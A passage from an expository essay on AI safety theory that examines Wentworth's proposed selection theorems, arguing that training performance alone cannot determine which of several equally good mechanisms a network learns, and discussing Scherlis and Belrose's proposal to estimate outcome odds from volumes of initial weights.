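Some AI safety researchers hope to prove what training will produce without following it step by step. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes looking for theorems about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or a market will favour, in the form "whatever the process selects has property Y". Its main example is the coherence theorems. These show that a betting strategy behaves as if it maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted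 average value of the outcomes, unless another strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Suppose that someone proves a theorem of this kind whose only premise is training performance:

for every network M, if M scores at least *c* in training, then M has property Y.

If a theorem proves that every network scoring at least *c* has property Y, then any two networks that score that high must share Y. In the parentheses task, a network that counts and one that checks nesting both score 100%, so no such theorem can prove that a trained network checks nesting. It can prove only what the two have in common, such as giving the right labels on the training strings. For the same reason, even a theorem whose premise covers performance on every possible string can't determine which of two mechanisms a network uses if both check nesting correctly.

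Wentworth allows for theorems about "most" optima or "broad" optima, where an optimum is a setting with the best possible performance. This leaves room for a theorem about distributions, but "most" is undefined without a way to count optima. In the two solved examples, both networks reach zero training loss and can represent any mixture with non-negative weights that add up to 1, but one network's solutions form a single bell curve while the other's form two clusters. Training performance and a list of possible solutions are therefore not enough to determine how likely each solution is.

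A theorem about how likely each mechanism is would need to specify the distribution of the initial weights, how the architecture turns weights into answers, and the training procedure, including the step size, the order of the examples and the stopping point. It would also need a definition of which weight settings count as each mechanism. Researchers can describe internal computations precisely enough to write such a definition only for very simple networks.

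These requirements conflict with one attraction of selection theorems. In a review under the post, a user called DragonGod praises the theorems for leaving out the details of the optimization process and using only its objective. This makes the results very general, but the omitted details determine how likely each of several equally good solutions is.

Under the formula from Scherlis and Belrose, a theorem could be useful without describing training exactly, as long as it limited the size of the density term. Suppose the volumes alone imply a 60% share for one rule, and a proof shows that the density term is between −0.1 and 0.1 in natural logarithms. The true share would then lie between about 58% and 62%. Using such a theorem would still require a precise estimate of the volumes.

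Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work measure the volume of initial weights that lead to each behaviour after training. This would give the odds of each behaviour almost directly, because it includes the effect of training. In the two-weight classifier, the volume is the area of the plane where *a* is greater than *b*, weighted by the normal distribution, and it equals exactly one half. For a network with millions of weights, the only proven way to estimate it is to draw initial weights at random, train from each and count the outcomes. Scherlis and Belrose hope to avoid this by measuring how small changes in the initial weights alter the final ones, but have not yet tried it.
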